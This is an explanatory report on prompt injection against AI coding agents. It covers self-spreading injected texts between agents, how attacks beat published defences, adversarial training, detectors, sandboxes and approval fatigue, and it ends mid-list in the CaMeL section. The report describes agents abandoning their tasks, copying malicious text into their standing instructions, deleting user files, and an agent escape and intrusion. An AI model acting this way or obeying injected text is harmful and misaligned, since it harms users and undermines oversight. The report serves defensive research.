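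Even with $R = 2$, the text may die out early by bad luck. Let $z$ be the probability that a chain started by one copy eventually ends. Each of its 20 readers must either make no copy or start a chain that also ends, so

$$z = (0.9 + 0.1z)^{20},$$

which gives $z \approx 0.18$. An attacker who plants one copy fails about 18% of the time, but one who plants five almost never does.

An $R$ below 1 can still cause harm. At 0.8, an attacker who plants 1,000 copies ends up with about 5,000 in total. The 531 websites carrying an identical malicious skill file suggest that bulk planting is easy, so an attacker may not need the text to spread indefinitely.

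How far injected text spreads depends as much on the number of readers as on the wording. If an agent copies the text only into a reply to one person, and only one agent reads it, $R$ (the average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise) can't be higher than 1, however persuasive the text is. A comment in a shared code file or a message in a busy Slack channel may have dozens of readers.

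### The Anthropic and EPFL experiments

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured copying over several steps in two sets of experiments at Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss university. It defines a "mind virus" as an idea or goal that makes an agent pass it on to others. An evolutionary search produced the texts, and the open model Kimi K2.5 wrote nearly all the variations because Claude models refused.

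In the first set, six agents shared a coding project. One started with a text in its instructions and could only send messages to the others. Texts promoting a harmless cause, such as protecting whales, spread among agents running on most of the models tested. A text promoting AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

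Some Gemini agents infected with the AI supremacy text abandoned their coding task, wrote programs to spread the text further, and changed start-up files so that it would persist. When the text had to pass through one intermediate agent to reach the rest of the team, it usually didn't get past that agent.

The second set is more useful for estimating $R$. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages, and then lost their memory of the conversation. Only the files on each agent's machine survived, so the text could reach the next pair only if an agent saved it in one of those files. One file, SOUL.md, works much like a rule file, because the harness loads it into the model's instructions at the start of every session. The texts contained instructions for concrete actions, such as deleting a user's files or running an install script from an unknown source.

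| Where the infected agent kept the text | Share of infected agents | Chance of infecting the next agent | Meetings needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 2 |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 6 |

The last column follows from $R = nq$, since $R$ is above 1 only if $n$ is larger than $1/q$. In 68% of attempts, agents that kept the text in an ordinary file failed because they never mentioned it to anyone. Much of the danger therefore seems to come from an agent's ability to rewrite its own standing instructions.

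These rates are probably higher than an attacker could expect in practice. Papadopoulos and colleagues put the text directly into the first agent's SOUL.md, and most agents had no other work to do. Agents with coding tasks spread it less, mainly because they focused on the project. The search also found no text that made Claude Haiku 4.5 pass on an instruction to steal secrets.

The model also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the text from its own SOUL.md and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the AI supremacy text, was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to these requests for action.

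Papadopoulos and colleagues then added one paragraph to each target agent's instructions, warning about self-spreading ideas. Infections fell to almost zero, and in many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the text. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports that the researchers evolved texts for 15 generations to try to overcome the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5, but none of the more than 150 candidates spread beyond one step.

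The result is impressive for a one-paragraph warning, but it may not hold against stronger attacks. The evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat two other defences that rely on prompting. The warning also describes ideas that try to spread, so an agent might not apply it to OpenAI's email attack, which looked like an ordinary rule about quoting messages.

The warning doesn't have to reach every agent to help. If a share $v$ of the readers is immune, the reproduction number becomes $(1-v)R$, which is below 1 when

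$$v > 1 - \frac{1}{R}.$$

At $R = 2$, protecting just over half of the agents stops growth. If each infected agent had 20 meetings, each with a 55% chance of infection, $R$ would be 11, and about 91% would need protection.

Papadopoulos and colleagues examined posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at this kind of spread but no clear success. Their own texts also failed to spread on a local copy of the site, partly because unrelated posts diluted them. Only a hybrid attack spread moderately well on the copy, with agents running Gemini 3 Flash. It used an ordinary malicious script to overwrite SOUL.md, so the agent didn't have to agree to copy anything.

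Papadopoulos and colleagues call the present risk from self-copying text limited, partly because agents on the same project, including coding agents, often share a machine, so an attacker who hijacks one can already reach whatever the others can. Such text becomes more useful to an attacker when a company gives its agents separate permissions and the agent that reads strangers' messages can't publish anything but can write to one that can.

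### What a business can lose

Stolen credentials are often the first loss, and the damage depends on what they give access to. The company has to work out which keys the agent could reach, replace all of them, and check what anyone did with them in the meantime. Cline's mix-up over its npm keys shows how easily a company can get this wrong. Stolen source code is harder to deal with because the company can't get it back. It can only replace any passwords in the code and try to fix weaknesses before the thief finds them.

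A tampered release passes the harm on to customers. The company has to withdraw the release, publish a clean version and persuade people to install it. It may also lose customers who no longer trust its updates.

Injections can also destroy data. The Hacker News reports that in one of the chain experiments, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 emptied a simulated home folder containing access keys and a software project after the injected text described it as a previous user's mess. A developer might need an afternoon to restore the files from recent backups, or might lose the project if there are none. Slow, scattered changes to many files would be harder to repair than one deleted folder, because someone would first have to find out which files are wrong.

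Work may stop as well. A company that suspects its coding agents will probably switch them off until it knows what happened, and may freeze releases too. The more the company depends on agents, the more this costs.

Investigating a compromise can itself be expensive. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent about $400,000 on API credits, which pay for the use of AI models, while investigating an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI company Hugging Face. Those agents had escaped from a security test, so this wasn't prompt injection, but investigators of a prompt injection attack may also have to work out what AI agents did from very long records. The intrusion lasted about four and a half days, and Cross puts the number of recovered actions at about 17,600. The $400,000 doesn't include anybody's working time. The case was unusually large and closely watched, so a small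 company investigating one hijacked agent would probably spend far less.

### Why many cheap attempts add up

A business can estimate its yearly loss from injections by multiplying the number of attempts, $a$, by the success rate, $p$, and the average loss from a success, $L$:

$$\text{expected loss} = a \times p \times L.$$

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's agents read 50,000 pieces of outside text a year, and one in 1,000 contains an injection, for a total of 50 attempts. Each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, and a success costs the company $200,000 on average. Attackers then automate their work and make ten times as many attempts.

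| | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes per year | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Chance of at least one, if attempts are independent | 22% | 92% |
| Expected loss per year | $50,000 | $500,000 |

If each injection costs the attacker two cents, the extra 450 attempts cost $9 and add $450,000 to the company's expected loss. The success rate is 0.5% in both columns, so a company that looked only at this rate would not notice that it had gone from probably avoiding a compromise in a given year to almost certainly suffering one.

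The average loss can mislead too. An average of $200,000 could mean that nine incidents in ten cost $20,000 each and the tenth costs $1.82 million. Most incidents would look affordable, but nearly all the expected loss would come from the rare one where the agent could reach something valuable, such as a release key. Taking that key away from the agent would save far more than modestly reducing the attack's success rate.

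The formula also helps estimate how much a defence is worth. In this example, halving the success rate is worth $25,000 a year against 50 attempts and $250,000 against 500. A safeguard that seemed too expensive before attackers automated may therefore be worth buying afterwards.

### Which incidents a company must report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include most software sold in the EU. Most of the Act applies from December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect the security of their products. Organisations that support open-source software ("stewards" in the Act) must report to the extent that they are involved in developing such products, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from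 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

1. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem.
2. It sends a full notification within 72 hours.
3. It sends a final report within a month for a severe incident, or within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability.

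The reports go to ENISA and a national response team through a shared platform. Markovic (2026) confirmed in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was running by mid-September.

Whether an injection triggers these duties depends on what it reaches. TechTarget lists the introduction of malicious code into a product among the severe incidents, and says that vulnerabilities patched before anyone exploits them don't count. Brombach (2026), in *CRA Reporting*, explains that an incident confined to a company's development systems matters only if it compromises or could compromise products.

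| Event | Does the Act require a report? |
|---|---|
| Researchers demonstrate a flaw in a coding agent, and the maker fixes it before anyone exploits it | No |
| Attackers exploit a flaw in a coding agent sold in the EU | Yes, from the agent's maker |
| An injection leads to a malicious release of a company's product | Yes, from that company |
| An injection steals a release key, but nobody uses it | Probably, because the product could have been compromised |
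| An injection deletes files on one developer's computer | Probably not |

A stolen key can be hard to report fully within the 24 hours, which start when the company becomes aware of the problem, because the company may need longer to learn which keys an agent could reach. Under the Commission's guidance, quoted by TechTarget, manufacturers are expected to update their reports as an investigation goes on, so a company can report first and add details later.

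The Act is less clear about a model's general tendency to follow injected text. It counts a vulnerability as actively exploited when there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused it, which seems to fit a successful injection. But the deadline for the final report depends on a fix, and nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. A maker would presumably have to treat a narrower change, such as a new permission rule, as the fix for that attack.

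If an agent leaks personal information, EU data protection law can also require the company to notify a regulator and the people affected, whether or not the company sells software. Contracts with customers often add their own deadlines.

### Who pays

These rules determine who must report an incident but don't settle who pays for it. The attacker is responsible in principle, but victims can rarely identify the attacker, let alone recover money. The agent itself can't be sued, so the loss falls on the business that ran it, the company that supplied it, or the customers, and contracts largely determine how they share it.

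Customers would usually turn first to the business whose product harmed them. That business chose to use the agent and decided what it could access, so it would struggle to blame the model for everything. It could try to recover its losses from the agent's supplier, but software contracts commonly limit what a supplier has to pay. The supplier could also point out that the business had switched off approvals or given the agent a release key. Public warnings such as the NCSC's make it harder for either company to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

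The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives some victims a claim that a contract can't exclude. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer remains liable for harm from a defect even if an outsider's actions contributed to it, as they do in every injection. But only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. A company that lost its source code would have to rely on its contracts or on general negligence law.

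A claimant would also have to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. This would be fairly easy if the harness let an injection turn off the harness's permission checks. It would be harder if the model had obeyed a well-disguised injection, because the supplier could reply that every model on the market sometimes does the same.

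## Does training against automated attacks make models resistant?

Developers can train their models to resist injection using attacks found by programs and attacker models, a method called adversarial training. It has made recent models much harder to hijack using attacks with fixed wording or the kinds of attack they trained on. Attacker models that a target hasn't trained against still get through, and in some tests they succeed most of the time.

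The training repeats four steps:

1. An attacker model attacks the current version of the target model in a sandbox, and the developer keeps the injections that work.
2. The target model tries the same tasks again with those injections in place.
3. A training algorithm rewards it for ignoring the injection and finishing the user's task.
4. The attacker model attacks the new version, and the developer trains on whatever still works.

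When training the browser agent in Atlas, OpenAI prioritized attacks that the agent still fell for. It can also add techniques it sees real attackers using, and it uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. OpenAI expects to keep doing this for years, because it thinks prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

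### Rewarding the agent for finishing its work

The reward has to cover the user's task as well as the attack. Let $c$ be 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and let $r$ be 1 if the attack succeeds, as before. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe a common choice of reward:

$$d = c\,(1 - r).$$

The agent earns a reward of 1 only if it completes the user's task and doesn't carry out the attacker's. The developer also mixes in tasks without injections, where the reward is $c$.

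If the reward were only $1-r$, an agent in the README example could get the full reward by stopping work as soon as it saw the stranger's sentence. It could also learn to abandon any file that contains an instruction, which would make it useless for adding installation steps. Refusing is a good response to a jailbreak because the user's request is harmful, but in an injection attack the user has asked for something harmless, and the agent usually needs the rest of the file to do it.

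A low attack success rate means little unless the developer also measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. Tests of needless refusal are useful too, since an agent may refuse legitimate requests that look a bit like injections.

Even the combined reward is crude, because it doesn't distinguish between two mistakes. An agent that ignores the injection but stops too early earns 0, the same as an agent that obeys the attacker.

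### Twelve defences that failed

Training against a fixed set of attacks doesn't help much. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They chose an attack to suit each defence and largely defeated all 12.

| Approach | Defences | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95%, over 95%, 98% |
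| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90%, 94%, 90%, 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80%, 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly defend against jailbreaks, and the others defend against prompt injection. The figure for Data Sentinel is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about the same as with no defence.

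The defences failed in different ways. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and the attacks got around it by presenting the attacker's goal as something the agent had to do before it could complete that request. Most attacks against the trained models were disguised as messages from the system. Data Sentinel instructs a test model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and raises an alarm if the model fails. The successful attack redefined the user's task in ordinary language, and the test model still repeated the key. MELON, which runs the agent twice, missed text that took effect in only one of the runs.

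The defences failed to different degrees, however. With GPT-5 mini as the target, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search budget would have raised these rates again. They also left out defences that set the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks couldn't succeed against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios.

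The trained models failed in much the same way as earlier image recognition models. Image models trained on a fixed set of misleading images were still easily fooled by new ones. Training helped only when a program kept searching for new misleading images as the model learned, and even then it protected the model only against the kinds of attack the program searched for.

### What OpenAI measured on GPT-5.6

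OpenAI's recent training is closer to the version that worked for images. According to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, the company used increasingly strong forerunners of GPT-Red to train each main model from GPT-5.3 onwards, and then used the finished GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6. The announcement gives four results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

- It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or about one in 2,000.
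- On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, it had six times fewer failures than the company's best production model of four months earlier.
- Injections that imitate the model's private reasoning succeeded less than 10% of the time, compared with over 95% on GPT-5.1.
- On several tests of indirect injection through developer tools and web browsing, it gave the right response more than 97% of the time.

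These improvements are large, but the first three results concern direct injection, so they are weak evidence about coding agents that read strangers' files. A sixfold drop could be from 60% to 10% or from 6% to 1%, so the ratio alone doesn't show how much risk remains. The fourth result is the most relevant to coding agents, and the failure rate there could still be as high as 3%.

OpenAI also tested the model's general abilities and how often it refused legitimate requests. According to the announcement, normal abilities were unaffected, so the model doesn't seem to have become safer by doing less.

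### Why outside researchers got much higher numbers

In September 2026, Yin and colleagues reported that their small attacker model, trained against progressively harder targets, achieved an ASR@10 of 93.8% against GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI's much lower figure of 0.05% measures something different.

| Target | Attacker | Injection | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
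|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red | Direct | 0.05% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Small trained model | Indirect | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Small trained model | Indirect | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Small trained model | Indirect | 69.6% | 93.8% |

The choice of target accounts for much of the gap. With the same attacker and test cases, ASR@10 is 93.8% on Luna and 7.3% on Sol. The attacker trained against Luna and Terra but not Sol, which probably exaggerates the difference between the models. Still, a company whose coding agent runs on Luna shouldn't rely on results for Sol.

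Counting matters as well, because OpenAI's 0.05% is an average over single attempts.

The first two rows give single-attempt rates for the same model, yet the rates differ by a factor of nearly 60. One reason may be that indirect injection is harder to resist, since the agent has to use the text that contains it. Another may be that Sol had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI ran its test in scenarios that it had kept out of training, but the attacks still came from GPT-Red. Sol had presumably not trained on attacks from the model that Yin and colleagues built. OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection found failure rates of up to 3%, roughly in line with the outside result of 2.9%, though the tests were different.

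Average attack success rates can also hide weaknesses on particular kinds of task. On AgentDojo, the attacker trained up to Terra had an ASR@10 of 17.7% against Terra on office tasks but 91.4% on Slack tasks. Attacks with fixed wording never worked on Terra in either group, so a developer who tested only with AgentDojo's standard attack would have seen a perfect score on both.

### What Anthropic and Google report for coding

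Anthropic publishes success rates for injections against coding agents, and they haven't fallen steadily. The February 2026 report for Claude Opus 4.6 listed no successes in 200 attempts. According to VentureBeat's account of a later Anthropic report, Claude Opus 4.8 resisted injections in coding tests less well than Opus 4.7. In June, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) quoted rates from the Claude Fable 5 report of 0.41% for that model and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attacks adapted to the target and were allowed 200 attempts at each scenario. Some of the changes between models may come from harder tests.

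Fable 5's resistance on this test depends heavily on whether 0.41% is a share of attempts or a share of scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.41% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed in about 56% of scenarios. At 2.09%, that rises to about 99%. The real figures would be lower, because successes tend to cluster in the easier scenarios. If 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios that fell within 200 attempts, Fable 5 is extremely resistant on this test.

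Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) says that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in the card. Anthropic tested the model's behaviour as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production.

Coding seems to be one of the easier settings to defend. VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attack attempts against Anthropic's browser agent succeeded without safeguards, across 129 test environments. It also reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface had a 57.1% success rate within 200 attempts, even with safeguards on.

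Google has published less. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had trained Gemini on injections from an automated attacker, which lowered the attack success rate without significantly affecting normal tasks. According to VentureBeat, the Gemini 3 model report lists prompt injection under mitigations but gives no success rate. The best available figures for coding come from outside the company. On AgentDyn's GitHub cases, the attacker that Yin and colleagues had trained up to Terra hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 11.0% of attempts and in 25.6% of cases within ten attempts. The ten-attempt rate was the lowest on those cases among the six models that the attacker hadn't trained against.

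### When more attacks make a weaker defence

Training on a larger number of successful attacks may not always make a model safer. Zorz (2026) reported that agents in the *PIPETTE* study were easier to hijack in three of four tests when trained on a larger collection of these attacks. The report appeared in a November 2026 Help Net Security article, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

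He and colleagues used two attack methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect injections on AgentDyn's 560 cases. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the cases and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the totals were much closer, at 1,783 and 1,671.

They then trained each model on each collection in two ways, by reinforcement learning with the reward $d$ and by imitation, in which the model learns to repeat what it did when the injection wasn't there. Finally, they attacked the trained models on 40 AgentDojo cases with three methods not used in training. The table shows how many cases the most successful of the three hijacked.

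| Model and training | Attacks from | Cases hijacked, of 40 | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer | 11 | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | PISmith | 19 | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | RL-Hammer | 6 | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | PISmith | 5 | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer | 10 | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | PISmith | 11 | 25.8% |
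| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | RL-Hammer | 6 | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | PISmith | 8 | 16.5% |

The evidence is weaker than the headline claim. Three of the four comparisons differ by only one or two cases, which could easily be luck. The two Llama collections were almost the same size, so they can't show much about the effect of size. On Qwen3-4B, where the sizes did differ, the larger collection did worse with reinforcement learning and slightly better with imitation. The result also compares two trained versions, so it doesn't mean that training made agents worse than no training. The experiment does show that a collection with far more successful attacks can fail to give a better defence.

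Task completion (last column) has to be measured alongside hijacking rates. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks and Llama 40.2%. Imitation gave Llama fairly low hijacking rates but cut its completed tasks by more than half, so some of its apparent resistance may come from doing less.

#### The same trick in new words

He and colleagues think the larger collection helped so little because its injections were repetitive. Suppose an agent falls for two tricks: text that pretends the user's task is already finished, and text disguised as an item on the agent's to-do list. An attacker model that discovers the first trick can keep earning reward by reusing it on new tasks with new names and phrasing. Training on a thousand such injections teaches the agent to ignore the first trick but gives it no practice with the second, and training on another thousand would add almost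 nothing.

RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage varied attacks, but these measures target wording, and an attacker model can reword an attack without changing the trick.

To check for repeated strategies, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection misled its target, leaving out details such as names and addresses. They condensed these descriptions into a short list of strategies. A second model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a separate set of injections. If an attacker model keeps producing new strategies, this score should rise during training. For RL-Hammer, it levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. For PISmith, it stopped rising or fell after the early rounds.

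Their own system, PIPETTE, adds a reward for new strategies. If $E$ is the score for how well the current list explains an injection, the extra reward is

$$r\,(1 - E),$$

so an injection earns it only by working and by using a strategy that isn't on the list. PIPETTE regularly updates the list and keeps the old entries, which stops the attacker model from going back to an earlier trick. The scores on the separate injections reached about 0.60 and 0.77. This is encouraging, though PIPETTE trains its attacker on the same kind of score, so it has an advantage on this measure.

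The PIPETTE defence trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. Zorz reports that after this training, fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on both small models, and that attacks with around 250 attempts broke at most 10% of the 40 cases on the three models tested. Those cases were hard, since simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected Qwen3-4B. After training, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. But these were small models doing everyday tasks, and nobody has yet shown the same gain for a leading coding agent facing an attacker as strong as GPT-Red.

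### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a separate program that looks for injections, so a developer can add one without retraining the main model. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained to tell harmless text from known attacks. Data Sentinel instead checks how the text affects a test model, and MELON checks the agent's tool calls.

Most text detectors give each piece of text a score and raise an alarm above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless text. Coding agents make this trade difficult because they read so much. If an agent reads 100 harmless files and command outputs during a task, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless text, the chance of at least one false alarm is

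$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%,$$

assuming the errors are independent. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but usually at the price of missing more attacks. Rule files are especially awkward, as the tests on PackHallu showed, because harmless ones also consist of instructions.

Nasr and colleagues measured the trade-off between resisting attacks and completing tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The second column below is the share of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks that the agent completed.

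| Detector | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PromptGuard hardly interfered with the agent's work, but it stopped almost no attacks. PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but with it the agent completed only about half as many tasks as it did without a detector.

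The adaptive search could see the text detectors' confidence scores as well as their alarms, while an outside attacker might see neither. However, human attackers also got past the detectors in Nasr and colleagues' red-teaming competition. In the PromptGuard challenge, a larger share of the attackers' submissions succeeded with the detector than without it for five of the six models. The detector can't have helped them, so they had probably improved with practice or put more effort into that version. Many of the texts that got through looked like routine office notes, so a detector couldn't block them without also blocking real notes.

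Detectors are more useful against attackers who don't adapt. PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely in these tests, and the bulk campaigns that researchers have found on real websites and in real projects mostly repeat one text. MELON reduced the number of completed tasks less than PIGuard did, though it has to run the model a second time to make its comparison.

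## What limits the damage when an injection succeeds?

Training and detectors make injections less likely to work, but some still succeed. Developers can also restrict what a hijacked agent can do, and most of these restrictions work whether or not the model notices the attack.

Sometimes the model has almost no sign that a request is malicious. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher playing the attacker tricked a colleague into running an emailed prompt in Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt asked Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the model's defences had nothing to flag, because the request came from the user. Only blocking the network connection or Claude's access to the file would have stopped the theft.

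### Sandboxes for files and the network

A sandbox works best when it restricts both file and network access. To leak a password, an agent has to be able to read it and send it over the network, so blocking either one prevents the leak.

Codex turns its sandbox on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands on a developer's computer can write only to the project and temporary folders and have no network access. The agent needs approval to exceed these limits. A few folders inside the project stay read-only, including the one that holds Codex's settings, so an injected command can't change those settings to loosen the rules. The Copilot flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2025 had allowed this kind of change.

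Claude Code's sandbox sets similar limits, but the user has to turn it on, and it covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, file tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments) still run directly on the user's machine. Putting the whole agent in a container or virtual machine isolates these too.

Attackers can send stolen data to any destination that a sandbox permits. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to reach Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that a hostile file could carry instructions and the attacker's own access key for those servers. Claude then uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account, and the network filter allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the session's own key. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such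 as github.com creates a similar risk, since attackers can have accounts there too.

A sandbox has to let a coding agent edit the project, so insecure code can still leave the sandbox as part of the finished program. A sandbox also can't restrict code that runs before the sandbox starts. Anthropic fixed three such flaws in Claude Code by making it wait to read a folder's settings until the user has agreed to trust the folder.

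The main drawback of sandboxing is upkeep. Anthropic calls it "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Installing packages, for example, needs the network. Codex's cloud version does this first, with the network on, and then runs the agent offline by default. A project whose tests call an outside service will still need an exception.

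In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) argue that coding tasks vary so much that fixed limits are too tight for some and too loose for others. Their system intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to delete a file. A language model judges whether each unfamiliar call is safe and whether the task needs it. In tests with 340 attacks, AgentBouncer cut the attacks' success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%, and the agent solved about as many tasks as without it. It added 47 seconds and less than half a cent per task.

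AgentBouncer can stop harmful actions that are hidden from the agent's own model. In one test, a tool checked a patch as advertised, then silently tried to delete a system file. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the check finish. But its judge is also a model, and about one attack in ten still worked, so it makes more sense to run AgentBouncer inside an ordinary sandbox than to use it instead of one.

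### Keys that expire and do less

An injection can't steal credentials that the agent can't access. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available during set-up and removes them before the agent starts. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside its virtual machine. It gives the machine a token that has fewer rights and works for one session, and the user can revoke this token separately.

A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use it, but a hijacked agent can still misuse it before it expires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions its holder has permission to take. Each credential should therefore also carry only the permissions its job needs, so that an agent that labels issues can't also publish software. Someone has to work out what those permissions are, and a job will fail if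 it is given too few.

### Separating readers from publishers

A project that lets an agent read strangers' issues should make sure nothing the agent writes can reach the release job. Giving the agent and the release job separate keys isn't enough, because on GitHub any automated job can write to the project's shared cache, even if its instructions never mention caching.

Khan recommended three changes to Cline: let the issue-sorting agent read files and use a few GitHub commands but not run others, build releases without the cache, and publish test versions under a different name from a different account. Building without the cache adds a few minutes to each release. Restricting the agent's commands has a bigger drawback, because the agent can still label a bug report but can't run the program to check it.

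Separating agents also gives less protection if the restricted agent can write to a more powerful one, which may treat another agent's summary as more trustworthy than raw outside text.

### Do people read approval requests?

A human approver can in principle stop any harmful action, but there is strong evidence that people approve by habit. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

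The testers may have cared less than real users would because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these requests. But the setting stayed the same throughout, so it doesn't easily explain the decline. Real users also avoid the requests when they can. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

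The usual reply is that people review approval requests better when there are fewer of them, at better points in the work. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. This is some evidence that they read plans more carefully, although they may reject a plan because they wanted something else. Sandboxing can also reduce the number of other requests. It cut them by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, because routine commands could run safely without approval.

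Fewer approval requests probably won't be enough, since even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Each request also has to show something a person can judge. A maintainer can reasonably decide whether to publish version 2.3.0, but not whether to run a set-up script that downloads its real commands later, as in 0DIN's demonstration.

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model checks actions in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study. People blocked only six that it allowed, so combining both would have raised the figure to 89.6%. However, auto mode relies on a model detecting the danger. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples, it missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

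These are the two products' documented defaults, as of late 2026, for a developer working interactively. The Claude Code column is based on Anthropic's page on permission modes.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | On | Off |
| Network access for commands | Off | Depends on the automated check |
| Who reviews risky actions | The user, or optionally a second model | A second model |

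When Claude Code runs unattended, it starts in manual mode and refuses anything that needs approval unless the developer has allowed it beforehand. It also ignores a project's settings file if the file would turn on auto mode or skip permission checks, so a downloaded project can't weaken the protections that way.

### Package checks and logs

A package can carry an attestation, a signed record of the source code and build job that produced it. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of Endor Labs advising users to notice when a package's attestations suddenly disappear. This catches a thief who uses a stolen key to publish from outside the usual build job, but not PackHallu, where the attacker publishes their own package in the normal way. A list of approved packages would catch PackHallu, but developers would have to wait for someone to approve each new package.

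Waiting before installing new versions is a useful check. The unauthorised Cline release was the latest version for about eight hours, so a company that waited a day would have avoided it. The delay would also hold back urgent security fixes, unless the company made exceptions for them.

Logs help a company find out what happened in an attack and undo it, though they don't stop it. Cline compared every release from the eight weeks of exposure with its source code or build records, and found only one that it hadn't authorised. Logs of the agent's own actions may reveal less. Anthropic points out that after a successful theft, the record may show only an authorised request that worked. Codex exports activity logs only if the user turns this on, and by default it leaves out the text of prompts because they can contain source code and other sensitive data. Committing work often also helps, since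 a developer can then go back to a version from before the attack.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It has three parts:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside text. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order.
2. A quarantined model reads the outside text and does jobs such as summarising it. It has no tools.
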